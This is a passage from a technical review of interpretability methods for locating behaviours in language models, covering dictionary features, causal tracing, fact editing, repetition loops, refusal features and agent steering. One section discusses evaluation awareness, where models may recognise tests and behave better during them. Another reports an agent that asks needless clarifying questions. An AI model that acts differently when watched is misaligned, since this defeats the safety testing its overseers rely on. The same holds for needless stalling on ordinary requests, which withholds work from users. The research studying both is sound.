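Suppose a dictionary keeps only the two highest-scoring features, and the top three scores are 5.0, 3.0 and 2.9. Removing a feature in the previous layer lowers the second score by 0.2. The graph predicts that the second feature's coefficient will fall from 3.0 to 2.8. But the third feature now has a higher score than the second, so the second feature's coefficient falls to 0 and the third feature's rises from 0 to 2.9. Li defines a feature's margin as the distance its score must move before the selection changes.

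Such switches are normal. In five pairs of public dictionaries for small Pythia models, zeroing one feature changed which features the next layer selected in 74% to 89% of cases. In those cases, features entering or leaving the selection accounted for an average of 73% to 84% of the squared change in coefficients. Comparison with a pair of ReLU dictionaries, which keep every positive score, shows that the TopK rule is responsible for this large share. In the ReLU pair, features crossed zero in 69% of cases but accounted for only 5% of the change, because a feature that crosses zero starts or ends near zero.

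Li's remedy is to add the predicted changes to all the scores and then select again. In one pair of Pythia 70M dictionaries, this reduced the median error from 0.739 to 0.121, where 0 is perfect and predicting no change scores 1. But when Li wrote the predicted coefficients back into the model, the remedy predicted the effect on subject-verb agreement less accurately, with an average error of 0.285 logits, compared with 0.146 for the ordinary graph and 0.237 for predicting no change.

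Much of the switching happens in the dictionary's description of the activations, not in the model. The features that enter and leave that description add up to a bigger change than the one in the activations, and the dictionary's reconstruction error shifts to cancel the excess. Li's patch kept that error fixed. So a feature that appears in layer 4 after someone ablates a feature in layer 3 may look like a backup component when it has only moved up one place in a ranking.

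Li also tested whether a graph from one seed carries over to another. The graph is W = EJD, where D is the earlier dictionary's decoder, J is the matrix of derivatives of the layer between them, and E is the later dictionary's encoder. If one can write seed A's directions as combinations of seed B's, with D_A = D_B M and E_A = N E_B, then

W_A = E_A J D_A = N E_B J D_B M = N W_B M,

so B's graph contains A's graph in another form.

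Li's dictionaries A and B were trained from different seeds. Combining B's features reproduced 85% of A's graph, by squared size, for the features that A had selected. The figure fell to 47% when B's graph kept only the features that B had selected. Restoring the tenth of B's unselected features closest to the selection cutoff recovered 73% of that loss, while restoring a random tenth recovered 11%. The connections are therefore mostly the same in both dictionaries, but the features selected as active differ, and published graphs normally show only the active features.

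Longer chains of dictionaries give worse predictions. When Li predicted a change two layers ahead by passing it through a dictionary in the middle, the error was at least 0.88, compared with 0.053 when the change was passed straight through the residual stream. These results all come from models with at most 160 million parameters, and larger models may behave differently.

### What shared dictionaries fix and what they blur

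When one dictionary covers several layers, features don't have to be matched between layers. Lawson and colleagues' design keeps a separate coefficient for each layer, so one can still see which layers a feature is active in. The drawback is that the same directions have to be used for the whole network. The dictionaries left about 10% of the variance unexplained in the Pythia models, 21% in Gemma 2 2B and 30% in Llama 3.2 3B.

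A crosscoder avoids that problem by using separate decoders, but each feature has only one coefficient per token for all layers. Lawson and colleagues began with a similar design and dropped it because it couldn't show at which layers a feature was active on a given token. They also point out that attention brings in information at successive layers, so the early and late activations at one token may have little in common.

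A crosscoder feature has one decoder length per layer, shared across all tokens, so the lengths can point to a location that is wrong for every token. Suppose some information reaches the residual stream at layer 5 on half of the tokens and at layer 20 on the other half, and a crosscoder represents it with one feature of strength 1. The best decoder length is then 0.5 for layers 5 to 19, the average of 1 and 0, and 1 from layer 20. These lengths make it look as if the model half-builds the feature at layer 5 and finishes it at layer 20, which never happens. A crosscoder with enough spare features might avoid the problem by learning two features.

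The features of cross-layer transcoders write directly to later layers. This fixes a different fault: Li's chains failed when a prediction had to pass through a new dictionary at every step. But the sparsity penalty still favours early features that replace later ones, so these transcoders can attribute part of a computation to too early a layer.

Residualized autoencoders are trained on what remains of a layer's activations after subtracting the part that an earlier layer predicts, so that the layer's dictionary describes only what is new. This should remove features that the layer merely inherited, which would make "a feature in layer 16" a much stronger claim. But it can also hide computation that the layer does perform. If layer 16 doubles a signal that was already there, a linear prediction from layer 15 will include the doubling, so the remainder will be zero and layer 16's dictionary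 will not show the change.

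## Whether a located layer is where intervening works

A localization claim can be tested without a dictionary. If a layer computes a behaviour, changing that layer should change the behaviour, and do so more effectively than changing any other layer. The result matters to developers because they usually want to locate a behaviour in order to alter it.

### Tracing a fact and rewriting it

Researchers have run this test longest on facts. In 2022 Meng and colleagues introduced causal tracing, a kind of activation patching, along with ROME, a method that edits a fact in a layer chosen by tracing. As Park and Jo explain in *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026), the researcher adds random noise to the embeddings of the subject (say, "Lionel Messi" in "Lionel Messi plays for"), which makes the right answer less likely, then copies clean activations back in at one token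 and one layer and measures what share of the lost probability returns.

Restoring one MLP output has very little effect, so researchers usually restore ten neighbouring layers at once. Meng and colleagues found high recovery for MLPs in the early to middle layers, at the last token of the subject, and concluded that the model recalls the fact there.

ROME then rewrites one of those MLPs. It treats the down-projection W as a memory that turns a key k (the MLP activations at the subject's last token) into a value Wk. It searches for a new value v* that makes the model give the new answer, and adds to W the matrix

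Δ = (v* − Wk)uᵀ / (uᵀk), with u = C⁻¹k.

Benz, Stöpler and colleagues (2026) give this formula in *KnowledgeDebugger*. C summarizes the keys that the layer usually receives, so that the edit disturbs other facts as little as possible. Multiplying out gives (W + Δ)k = Wk + (v* − Wk) = v*, so the edited MLP returns exactly the new value.

This algebra works at any layer. It requires only that some value written there can produce the new answer, whether or not the layer held the old fact, so one might expect editing to succeed in more layers than tracing identifies. In 2023 Hase and colleagues found that tracing is a poor guide to where editing works. Benz and colleagues describe the best layer for editing and the layer found by tracing as largely unrelated.

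### The same comparison in diffusion models

Park and Jo repeated the comparison in masked diffusion models, which start with a blank answer and fill in its tokens over several steps instead of writing from left to right. They mainly used LLaDA, which has 8 billion parameters, and Dream, which has 7 billion. They located facts by tracing, by gradient attribution, and by ablating ten neighbouring MLPs at a time.

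The three methods ranked the layers similarly. The correlation between the attribution and tracing rankings was 0.90 in LLaDA and 0.98 in Dream, and between the ablation and tracing rankings it was 0.95 and 0.98. Some of this agreement comes from smoothing, since every score covers ten layers and adjacent scores share nine of them. But all three methods' scores also peaked in the early to middle layers, which smoothing alone wouldn't cause.

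Park and Jo then edited four neighbouring layers at a time and moved this window through the network. Tracing results correlated with editing success at 0.98 in LLaDA but only 0.33 in Dream.

Dream's rank correlation of 0.33 is weaker evidence against tracing than it seems, though it looks like what Hase and colleagues found. Editing works well over a wide range of Dream's layers, and a rank correlation gives tiny differences the same weight as large ones. Suppose five windows have tracing scores of 50, 40, 30, 20 and 10, and edits there succeed 96%, 94%, 95%, 97% and 93% of the time. The rank correlation is only 0.30, yet editing the window with the highest tracing score would succeed just one percentage point less often than editing the best window. In both LLaDA and Dream, the best window for editing was layers 4 to 7. The Dream results mainly show that editing success needn't peak sharply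 at one layer.

In DiffuGPT-m, one of the smaller models tested, the mismatch between tracing and editing is clearer, but it concerns the token rather than the layer. Tracing peaks at the first token of the subject, but edits there succeed 62% of the time, compared with 91% at the last token.

An edit can also fail for reasons unrelated to its location. In LLaDA, edits succeed 92% of the time when the new answer is one token long, but 27% of the time when it is four tokens long. The editing method searches for a value that works when the whole answer is blank, but a model writing a four-token answer also has to continue from partly filled ones. When Park and Jo included partly filled answers in the search, success on four-token answers rose to 73% with edits in the same layers. Searching for longer with only blank answers gave 39%. Someone who saw only the original 27% might have blamed the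 choice of layers.

### A fact that moves when reworded

If a model stored a fact in one layer, tracing should find the same layer however the prompt is worded. Benz and colleagues tested this in GPT2-XL, which has 48 layers, using prompts that the model completes with "Paris". Tracing found layer 16 for "The Eiffel Tower is in the middle of", layer 12 for "You can find the Eiffel Tower in the city of", and layer 20 for "The Eiffel Tower remains the most iconic structure in". For two prompts about the Space Needle, it found layers 18 and 14. With both prompts, "Seattle" was already among the model's ten most likely next words by layer 3, apparently because the prompt contained "downtown".

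These are a few examples chosen to demonstrate a software tool, and Benz and colleagues say that the results tended to fall in a similar region. Layers 12 to 20 span a sixth of the network. If the tool restores ten layers at a time, as is usual, an eight-layer shift is smaller than the range one measurement covers. The wordings also give the model different clues, so it may actually retrieve "Paris" in slightly different ways. The shift is consistent with the claim that GPT2-XL recalls such facts somewhere in its first half, but it undermines choosing a single layer to edit from one trace.

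### Repetition loops

Google's Gemma 4 models sometimes get stuck repeating an item when writing long lists. When asked for the 88 constellations, the smallest model, E2B, gave mostly correct names up to number 47 and then wrote "Volans" 41 times. In *When Can One Neuron Fix Repetition Loops in LLMs?*, Lazaridis, Sharma and colleagues (2026) looked for the source of these loops. They took a looping answer, ablated the attention or MLP output of each layer in turn, and measured how the probability of the next repeated token changed.

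In E2B the signal was strongest in layers 13 to 15, but the most effective edit was in earlier layers. It reversed the effect of one neuron in layer 10 and tripled that of another in layer 12. This reduced loops from 13 in 128 answers to none on the prompts used to choose the edit, and from 6 in 96 to 1 on a separate set. However, on the separate prompts that had a fixed list of correct items, the share of those items that the model named fell from 80% to 70%.

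Lazaridis and colleagues suggest that the ablations show where the model writes the repeated word once it is stuck, while the edit changes whether it gets stuck. That is plausible, and it would make both locations correct. But the location found by ablation may be unreliable. When the team repeated the ablations on six more looping answers per model, the layer with the strongest effect never matched the one they originally selected. The gap between layers 13 to 15 and layers 10 and 12 might therefore have been different with another looping answer.

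In the three larger models, the team edited layers that the original ablations had pointed to. The clearest success was in E4B, where loops on the separate prompts fell from 18 to 2 out of 96. Five random edits to other neurons in the same layer did worse, which supports the choice of neurons but doesn't test the choice of layer.

### A small push as a forecast

Jing, Tian and colleagues (2026) ask in *Predictive Memory Localization* how a researcher could predict whether steering will work. For each of 3,000 questions, they built directions that separate a right answer from a wrong one at two middle layers of Qwen3-1.7B.

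They then steered with each direction and measured the change in the answer margin, log p(right answer) − log p(wrong answer). They counted an intervention as successful if it moved the margin further in the intended way than 95% of random directions did.

The team intervened at a strength of 0.1 in either direction and used the model's response to forecast whether interventions at 0.25 and 0.5 would succeed. They compared this with static signs of location, such as how cleanly the direction separated the two answers. On 500 of the questions, a forecast from the model's initial confidence and basic details of the intervention ranked a successful case above an unsuccessful one 66% of the time. Adding the static signs raised this to 68%, and adding the response to the weak intervention raised it to 80%. Results were similar in two other models. Averaged over all outcomes, including damage to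 related knowledge and general abilities, the full forecasts scored between 0.801 and 0.828 in the three models, where 0.5 is chance.

It isn't very surprising that a small push predicts the effect of a larger push in the same direction. The comparison also covers only two layers per model, so it can't show whether static evidence would have identified the best layer overall. The effects are modest too. The best direction in the main study succeeded on 13.1% of questions, against 9.5% for random directions, and success means only that the margin shifted, which often leaves the written answer wrong. Still, the experiment is a good reason not to assume that steering will work at a layer because activations separate cleanly there.

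Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Vision-Shaped Thinking in Text-Only Reasoning through Multimodal Training*, found a similar gap in BAGEL and Janus-Pro, which handle both text and images and have separate routes for understanding images and generating them. Removing a direction derived from the generation route hurt spatial reasoning in text more than it hurt logic. A probe could read spatial information from the understanding route too, but removing the corresponding direction didn't affect spatial reasoning selectively.

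### An agent that asks too many questions

*Human Interventions as Labels* (Zavattari, Tommasi and Prencipe, 2026) tests steering and weight editing on the same behaviour. The agent sees three items and a request such as "ship the draft addressed to Sam". It can act or ask a clarifying question, and it often asks even when only one item fits. The study covers one model from each of five families.

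For each layer, they trained a probe at the last token of the prompt to predict whether the agent would ask. They then used the probe's direction d, scaled to length 1, to set the activation's position along that direction to a target value t:

h′ = h + (t − h·d)d.

The mild version set t to the average for cases where the agent acted. The strong version overshot that average by the distance between the "act" and "ask" averages. At the best layer, the strong version turned 72% to 100% of needless questions into actions. The mild version turned 12% to 20% into actions in four families and 75% in the fifth, Phi-4. Zavattari and colleagues tested random directions only with the mild version, and they had no effect at these layers.

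In all five families, they found a place where steering works. They chose it because steering worked best there on training examples, so its success on new examples shows that the effect is reliable, but not that some other measure of location predicts where steering works. The probe would have been a poor guide because it could detect the coming decision well before the layer where steering became effective. In Qwen2.5-3B, which has 36 layers, steering had no effect at layer 20, but changed 23% of cases at layer 24 and 97% at layer 28.

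Editing the weights gives a more independent test. The team trained small additional weight matrices on corrected examples, either in a band of layers around the located site or in all layers. To pass, an edit had to at least halve both the number of interventions by a simulated overseer and the overseer's total workload. It also had to lose no more than 10 of about 100 useful questions and lower the score on a test of general ability by no more than 5 points.

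| Model | Relative depth of steering site | Runs passed, located band only | Runs passed, all layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.78 | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
| gemma-2-2b | 0.81 | 0 of 1 | 1 of 1 |
| OLMo-3-7B | 0.66 | 0 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| Mistral-Nemo-12B | 0.55 | 0 of 3 | 2 of 3 |
| Phi-4 | 0.55 | 1 of 3 | 3 of 3 |

Editing the located band clearly worked best in Qwen. It failed every time in gemma, OLMo-3 and Nemo, and in Phi-4 the result changed from run to run. The team had written down two rules for predicting which kind of edit would work best, one based on the geometry of the directions and the other on the depth of the site, but both failed on new models.

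Training in the located layers had a large effect on the behaviour, so the failures don't show that those layers were irrelevant. The edited gemma model stopped asking questions altogether, even when two items fitted the request, and Nemo stopped asking most of its useful questions. The model learned never to ask, when it should have learned to ask only when necessary.

The width of the band probably explains part of this. In gemma, three layers were too few even to learn the corrections. Eight to twelve layers produced the model that never asks, and 18 of the 26 layers were enough to learn when asking is appropriate. The main comparison was between the located band and the whole network, not an equally wide band elsewhere, so it mixes the effects of an edit's location and its size. In OLMo-3, the team edited layers 13 to 20, but their later, stricter procedure put the best steering site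 just outside that band, at layer 21.

### Awareness of being tested

This problem may matter most for safety when the behaviour is evaluation awareness, a model's ability to tell that it is being tested. A model that recognizes a test might behave better during it than in ordinary use, so researchers want to find this recognition inside the model and, ideally, switch it off during safety tests.

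Nayan, Sampath Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability*, trained probes at every layer of 35 open models to separate test-like from ordinary contexts. The layer where the probe worked best was a median of 46% of the way through the network. In three models, however, steering at a single layer barely changed how well the model could tell transcripts of tests from transcripts of real use. The score changed by at most 0.017, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

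Steering at layers 4, 9 and 15 together had a larger effect, lowering the same score by up to 0.123 and changing how often the model complied with harmful requests. Steering along random directions did neither. This could mean that several layers share the representation, which would fit the distributed view. But the team ran this test on Llama 3.1 8B, which wasn't one of the three models steered at a single layer, so the larger effect might come from the model.

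Single-layer steering can also have larger effects than these results suggest. Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, steered one layer at a time in four models and had another model rate how openly each answer showed awareness of a test, on a scale from 0 to 3. The average rating started close to zero and rose by 0.2 to 1.5 points, depending on the model.

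The two teams measured different things, and a model can mention a test more often without getting better at recognizing one. They may also have intervened at very different strengths. Heidari and colleagues scaled their direction to the average length of the activations at each layer, with a maximum equal to that length. Nayan and colleagues used strengths of up to 1.2 with a normalized direction. If that means 1.2 times a vector of length 1, the intervention would be tiny compared with typical residual stream activations, and its small effect would be little evidence about the layer.

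The location of the best probe also varies between studies. Feng, Minegishi and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention*, found that their best probe for QwQ-32B, a reasoning model with 64 layers, read the residual stream just before layer 63. It ranked a test-related text above a deployment-related one 81% of the time. This seems to put evaluation awareness at the very end of the network instead of near the middle.

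The model may be part of the reason. Some of the 35 models could still peak late with a median of 0.46, and QwQ-32B is larger than most of the models Nayan and colleagues tested.

The choice of token is at least as likely an explanation. Feng and colleagues gave the model a question about its situation, answered once with "Testing" and once with "Deployment", and read the activations at the answer. Nayan and colleagues averaged their probe's score over all the tokens of a prompt. A probe at the answer may partly detect the answer that the researchers supplied, which a probe averaged over the prompt can't do. The choice of score probably matters less, because both teams tested how well the probe ranks one kind of text above the other, on questions from the same dataset.

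Heidari and colleagues show that the choice of token can matter this much within one model. In a 49-billion-parameter Nemotron model, a probe for telling tests from ordinary conversations works best in the earliest layers when it reads the last token of the prompt, and falls to about chance in later layers. When they average over all tokens instead, the probe also works in the middle layers. This doesn't prove that the choice of token explains the result in QwQ-32B. Running both kinds of probe on that model would test whether it does.

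Even if layer 63 is the best place to read evaluation awareness, it would be an odd place to change it, because the model has almost no computation left in which to use the altered information. A probe only needs the relevant information to be present at a layer, but steering also needs enough later layers to act on it.

### Does a mismatch refute the location?

Localists can reply that the layer where a behaviour can be edited need not be the layer that computes it. Suppose three layers in a row multiply a signal by 3, 1 and 2, so that an input x comes out as 6x. The middle layer leaves the signal unchanged, yet changing its 1 to 2 doubles the output, just as changing the 3 to 6 or the 2 to 4 would. How well an edit works at a layer, even compared with edits elsewhere, therefore doesn't show whether that layer computes the behaviour.

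One of Benz and colleagues' examples suggests that real edits can work like this. When GPT2-XL completes "Elon Musk was born in", a word associated with South Africa first appears among the ten most likely next words at layer 39. After a ROME edit at layer 17 changes the answer to "Germany", "Germany" is already the most likely next word at layer 24. If the edit had simply replaced the stored country, "Germany" should have appeared at about the same depth as the old answer. It seems more likely that the edit added a shortcut. The example covers only one edited fact, but it fits ROME's algebra, which can force a new value into a layer regardless of what that layer did before.

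The reply is reasonable, but if a better edit elsewhere isn't evidence against a location, then good steering at that location is only weak evidence for it. Many claims about where models compute refusal rest on steering. Localists would instead have to rely mainly on restoring or removing the model's own activations. This comes closer to measuring what the model normally does, although self-repair can make an important layer look dispensable.

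Evidence of that kind gives them mixed support. The agreement between three methods in LLaDA and Dream supports their view. But the layer found by tracing changed when Benz and colleagues reworded a fact, and the layer found by ablation changed when Lazaridis and colleagues used a different looping answer. Treating editing as a separate matter doesn't explain either change, because neither experiment involved editing.

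Accepting the reply also means giving up part of what made localization attractive, since developers hoped that finding the responsible layers would show them where to intervene. Park and Jo traced the facts in their models and found the expected region, but still chose which layers to edit by trying every window.

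## Whether claims about refusal survive a change of dictionary

Refusal is the most studied safety behaviour, and several teams now describe it in terms of dictionary features. Their two claims about location are that different kinds of refusal share a core of features and that the features for harmful requests start to matter around the middle of the network. Both claims would be more convincing if they also held with a second dictionary.

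### Eleven kinds of refusal

Chat models decline requests for many reasons besides harm. In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) collected eleven categories of refusal from four datasets. Six concern safety or content policy, such as hate speech and help with crimes. Two concern things the model can't do, two requests too vague or incomplete to answer, and one harmless requests that models wrongly refuse.

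For each category, the team averaged the residual stream separately over 32 requests the model should decline and 32 ordinary ones, and took the difference between the two averages as the refusal direction. At layer 20 of the chat version of Gemma 2 9B, the similarity between two categories' directions was typically 0.4 to 0.6 and ranged from −0.06 to 0.92. Sampling noise can't explain these differences between categories, because directions estimated from different requests in the same category had an average similarity of at least 0.95.

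Steering along these distinct directions had similar effects, but some directions needed much stronger steering than others. The test set was built so that the unsteered model refused half the harmful requests and half the harmless ones. At the strength the team reports for Gemma, every direction made it refuse at least 92% of both, which left little room for the directions to differ. At three tenths of that strength, it refused between 38% and 82% of harmless requests, depending on the direction. In Qwen 7B, the direction for incomplete requests had practically no effect.

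The directions also change how the model refuses. In Gemma, every refusal along the direction for humanizing requests (which treat the model as a person) cited the model's limitations, while refusals along the safety directions mostly mentioned harm or illegality. The pattern was weaker in Llama, where refusals along the humanizing direction also used safety language most often.

### How large is the shared core?

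To explain the similar effects, Joad and colleagues turned to Gemma Scope dictionaries with 16,384 features at layers 9, 20 and 31. They scored each feature j by

Δⱼ = (share of refused requests on which j fires) − (share of answered requests on which j fires).

Averaging the decoder vectors of a category's ten best features gave a direction that increased refusal much as the original direction did. Random features had a far weaker effect.

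The team then listed the 1,000 best features for each category. At layer 20, any two lists shared between 767 and 977 features. Two random lists would share about 61 (1,000 × 1,000 / 16,384). The team concludes that refusal has a reusable core plus a tail of features for particular categories.

The size of the core is doubtful. The paper reports that about 893 features appear in all eleven lists at layer 20, which is impossible if two of the lists share only 767. A list of 1,000 is also very long for one token position, since only about 91 features of the layer-20 dictionary are active at a time on average. The lists may therefore include many features that rarely fire at that position. If such features tie at a score of zero and the software always sorts ties in the same order, the lists will overlap whatever the model does. Comparing much shorter lists would avoid this.

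The short lists of features that the team labelled contain both shared and specific ones, but the labels change with the data. One feature was labelled as missing input in the combined data, and as malware and doxxing (publishing private information) in a set of requests about crime. Someone who saw only the second label could easily mistake it for a feature specific to crime.

These results all come from one token position, just before the model starts to answer. Joad and colleagues chose it because they think the model's response is settled by then, but they acknowledge that information about harm may appear earlier, at the end of the user's request. Some of the shared features may therefore relate more to the apology the model is about to write than to its reason for refusing. Finding a core of shared features at the end of the request would be better evidence that the model recognizes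 different grounds for refusal in the same way.

The general claim that kinds of refusal overlap doesn't depend on a dictionary. *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* compares refusals of harmful requests with refusals of unanswerable ones, using matched questions and whole activations. The directions for these two kinds of refusal have a similarity of 0.70 to 0.79 across six models, measured at the layer where they are most similar. In Gemma 2 9B the similarity is 0.71, well above the 0.13 to 0.31 that Joad and colleagues found between their main safety category and the four categories about inability or unclear requests. The two studies don't compare quite the same kinds of refusal, and the matched questions remove differences in topic that probably remain in Joad and colleagues' directions. So the amount of overlap depends on the prompts even when no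 dictionary is used.

### Different directions with the same effect

A second dictionary might supply a different refusal feature that works equally well. Kazei (2026), in *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models*, found something close to this in Qwen3-1.7B, using questions whose answers the model didn't know. Kazei obtained one refusal direction from a probe, one from a feature in the public Qwen-Scope dictionary, and one by direct optimization. The directions were 50 to 81 degrees apart, so their cosine similarities were at most 0.64, below the threshold of 0.7 that Paulo and Belrose used to match features.

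Pushing the model along any of the three directions made it begin most of its wrong answers with the opening of a refusal. But only about a third of these openings led to an actual refusal, and forcing the model to start with the same words led to refusals about as often. The three directions may therefore be more alike in triggering an opening phrase than in making the model decline. The experiment still shows why anyone comparing dictionaries has to test separately whether they contain the same feature and whether their features have the same effect.

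### Three layers out of forty-two

Khindkar and Povarova (2026), in *Refusal Register is Causally Steerable*, come closer to a claim about location. They gave the same Gemma model harmful requests and self-reference requests, such as asking for its system prompt (the developer's hidden instructions). At layers 9, 20 and 31, they ablated the 250 features most associated with each kind of request. A judge model then rated each answer's compliance from 0 to 5 and classified the answer as a formal refusal, a deflection or neither.

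| Features removed and requests tested | Measure | Layer 9 | Layer 20 | Layer 31 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harm-related, on harmful requests | Rise in compliance score | 0.05 | 0.85 | 0.75 |
| Harm-related, on harmful requests | Formal refusals lost, out of 20 answers | 1 | 6 | 5 |
| Self-reference, on self-reference requests | Rise in compliance score | 0.35 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Self-reference, on self-reference requests | Formal refusals lost, out of 20 answers | 3 | 5 | 3 |

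Khindkar and Povarova conclude that the harm-related features begin to matter by layer 20, while the self-reference features already have an effect at layer 9. The first conclusion is plausible, but the second is much weaker because each cell has only 10 to 20 prompts. The 95% interval for self-reference at layer 20 runs from −0.15 to 0.55, which includes both zero and the 0.35 measured at layer 9. The self-reference effect also peaks at layer 9 on the compliance score but at layer 20 on the count of formal refusals. For harm, the effects at layers 20 and 31 can't be ranked because their intervals, 0.30 to 1.50 and 0.15 to 1.50, overlap too much.

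The layers are also hard to compare because their features differ in kind. The top harm-related features at layer 9 concern topics such as step-by-step guides and chemical reactions, while those at layer 31 concern apologies and warnings. A weak effect at layer 9 could mean that the model hasn't yet connected the request with refusing, or that later layers use features other than the 250 most active ones.

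Layer 9 looks different under steering. Joad and colleagues varied the layer of their feature directions and found that all three layers produced similar curves, though deeper layers needed weaker steering. The two teams used the same model and the same collection of dictionaries, so the difference probably comes from the intervention, since steering can work at a layer where the model doesn't normally write the direction.

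Both teams were limited to layers 9, 20 and 31 because, according to Google's *gemma scope* model card, the collection covers the chat version of Gemma 2 9B only at those layers. They therefore could not have seen a peak at layers 10 to 19 or 21 to 30, or in the last ten layers. "Emerges at layer 20" can only mean that the effect appears after layer 9 and no later than layer 20. Khindkar and Povarova acknowledge the limitation and propose a denser search between those two layers. Researchers could try the base model's dictionaries, which cover every layer, on the chat model, but they would first have to check how well those dictionaries reconstruct the chat model's activations.

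Measurements on whole activations suggest that the layers without dictionaries matter. In *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis*, the directions for the two kinds of refusal agree most at a relative depth of 0.25 to 0.50. In Gemma that is roughly layers 10 to 21, nearly all of which lie between the first two dictionaries. The signal specific to unanswerable questions becomes strong only in the final layers, mostly after the third dictionary. These results show how directions align, not where the model computes refusal, but a study limited to the three dictionaries would have missed most of the pattern.

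The order of events is also disputed. *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis* describes a shared commitment to refuse, followed by a specific reason. Khindkar and Povarova find nearly the reverse. Removing harm-related features at layer 20 barely changes compliance with self-reference requests (0.05), but removing them at layer 31 raises it by 0.65 (interval 0.05 to 1.35). They interpret this difference between layers as evidence for two separate mechanisms, though two detectors that feed one late mechanism for writing refusals would explain the layer 31 effect at least as well. Both accounts could be true if the model also adds its specific reasons after layer 31, but testing that would require measurements at the missing layers.

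One of Khindkar and Povarova's findings, that harm-related directions affect the style of a refusal, holds up without a dictionary. They took the average difference in activations between harmful and ordinary requests and added it to self-reference requests at layer 20. The model still refused over 80% of the time, but its use of phrases about danger and illegality rose from 2.55 to 10.37 per 100 tokens. Random directions of the same strength left the figure at 2.16 or below. Answers had the same safety-conscious tone when the team instead used harm-related features to induce refusals of ordinary questions, so two methods support the finding, at least at layer 20.

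### What newer dictionaries cover

Dictionary coverage is much better for newer models. *Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025) describes dictionaries trained for every layer of five Gemma 3 models, whose release was announced in December 2025 (Google DeepMind, 2025). *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) presents a collection for the chat versions of Qwen3 and compares it with the other large collections.

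| Collection | Models | Layers | Sites for sparse autoencoders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Scope | Llama 3.1 8B | Every layer | Residual stream, attention output, MLP output |
| Gemma Scope 2 | Gemma 3, 270M to 27B | Every layer | Residual stream, attention output, MLP output |
| Qwen-Scope | Qwen3 and Qwen3.5, base versions | Every layer | Residual stream |
| Qwen3-Instruct SAE | Qwen3 1.7B and 4B, chat versions | Every layer | Residual stream, attention output, MLP output |
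| Qwen3-Instruct SAE | Qwen3 8B, chat version | 0 to 8 | Residual stream |

Google's Gemma Scope 2 has dictionaries for every layer of the chat version of the 4B model, but not every kind at every layer. The *gemma scope 2 4b it* model card lists a small choice of widths and sparsity levels for all layers and a wider choice for only four. The crosscoders cover the same four layers, while the cross-layer transcoders cover the whole model. Transcoders are now fairly common. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) lists public ones for Gemma 3, Llama 3.1 8B and four sizes of Qwen3.

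He et al. had dictionaries at three sites in every layer of two chat models. Their refusal experiment used one feature per model, from the residual stream of layer 18 in Qwen3-1.7B and layer 19 in Qwen3-4B. They chose each layer by testing whole refusal directions, without the dictionaries, and excluded the last fifth of the network. Steering with the chosen feature raised the 4B model's refusals from 69% to 95% on one set of unsafe requests, and from 3% to 52% on the safe ones. They didn't compare the chosen feature with features from other layers, sites or dictionaries.

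Joad et al. and Khindkar and Povarova both varied the layer, but neither team compared sites, families or seeds. Agreement across Gemma Scope's layers can't show whether a finding would hold with a different seed, because all its dictionaries started from the same seed.

### A test that could decide the matter

A decisive test would fix one chat model, one set of prompts, one token position and one measure of refusal. It would use pairs of closely matched requests, one harmful and one harmless. The researchers would copy a chosen group of features from the harmful run into the harmless run and calculate

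E = (R_patched − R_harmless) / (R_harmful − R_harmless),

where R is how strongly the model favours refusal words over compliance words. An effect of 1 means that the copied features produce the whole difference. This design measures how refusal arises without disabling it. Then the researchers would vary the layer, site, dictionary family and seed.

How researchers choose features matters as much as where they look for them. Guo, Li and Chen (2026) show in *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* that features which track a behaviour closely need not affect it. When a Gemma model completed a sentence about the language people speak in Turkey, ablating the top-ranked feature barely changed the answer's probability, while ablating the 23rd raised it from 0.349 to 0.403. Across four pairs of models and dictionaries, gradient estimates correctly predicted the direction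 of an ablation's effect in 91% to 97% of cases, compared with only 17% to 35% for predictions from a probe. The test should therefore select features by their estimated effect on one set of prompts and measure their actual effect on another. Otherwise, a layer could look unimportant because the test selected its most active features instead of those that affect the behaviour.

Taking the same number of features from each dictionary, as Khindkar and Povarova did, doesn't equalize the interventions. *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions* (Hoang, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2026) compared three types of dictionary at layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, all with about 65,000 features. For a task on identifying a city's country, the same method selected 12,900 features from one type, 3,654 from another and 2,828 from the third. A group of 250 features could be a tiny part of the relevant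 set in one dictionary and a sizeable part in another.

Matching the size of the change is better, but size can be measured in several ways. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Strength Controls Change How Interventions Compare Across Sparse Autoencoder Codes*, kept the dictionary and the group of features fixed and changed only how they calculated the coefficients. Their task was subject-verb agreement in Llama 3.1 8B. The original intervention switched the model's answer in 175 of 304 cases. When they scaled the alternative to the same vector length, it failed to switch 11 of those cases and switched one other. When they scaled it to change the model's output probabilities by the same total amount, every answer matched the original intervention's. On a small test with "himself" and "herself", however, matching the length separately at each token gave the closest agreement.

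The choice of rule can thus create or hide a disagreement. Matching interventions by their effect on the output for the test prompts would be a poor way to compare layers, because that effect is what the test is supposed to measure. One alternative is to apply each intervention while the model processes unrelated text, scale it until it changes the predictions there by a fixed amount, and then measure its effect on refusal. Researchers should also report the unscaled results, which show the effect of the model's own activations.

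The test needs two baselines at every layer and site. The first uses random features of similar strength. These aren't always harmless. In He and colleagues' experiment, steering with a random feature cut the 4B model's refusals of unsafe requests from 69% to 2%, probably by disrupting the model generally. The second baseline copies the whole difference in activations without using a dictionary. If this has a strong effect at layer 12 but features from both dictionaries have little effect there, the dictionaries have missed something.

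This worry is realistic because dictionaries fit some places better than others. In Qwen3-1.7B, He and colleagues' residual-stream and MLP dictionaries preserve the model's performance well in the first two layers, noticeably less well in the layers just after, and better again in later ones. Dictionaries for attention outputs generally preserve it less well. Without the undecomposed baseline, a dip in layer 3 caused by a poorly fitting dictionary could be mistaken for a fact about refusal.

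The test needs 72 dictionaries, one for each combination of four layers, three sites, two families and three seeds. A team could take some of them from public collections but would probably have to train the repeats with new seeds itself.
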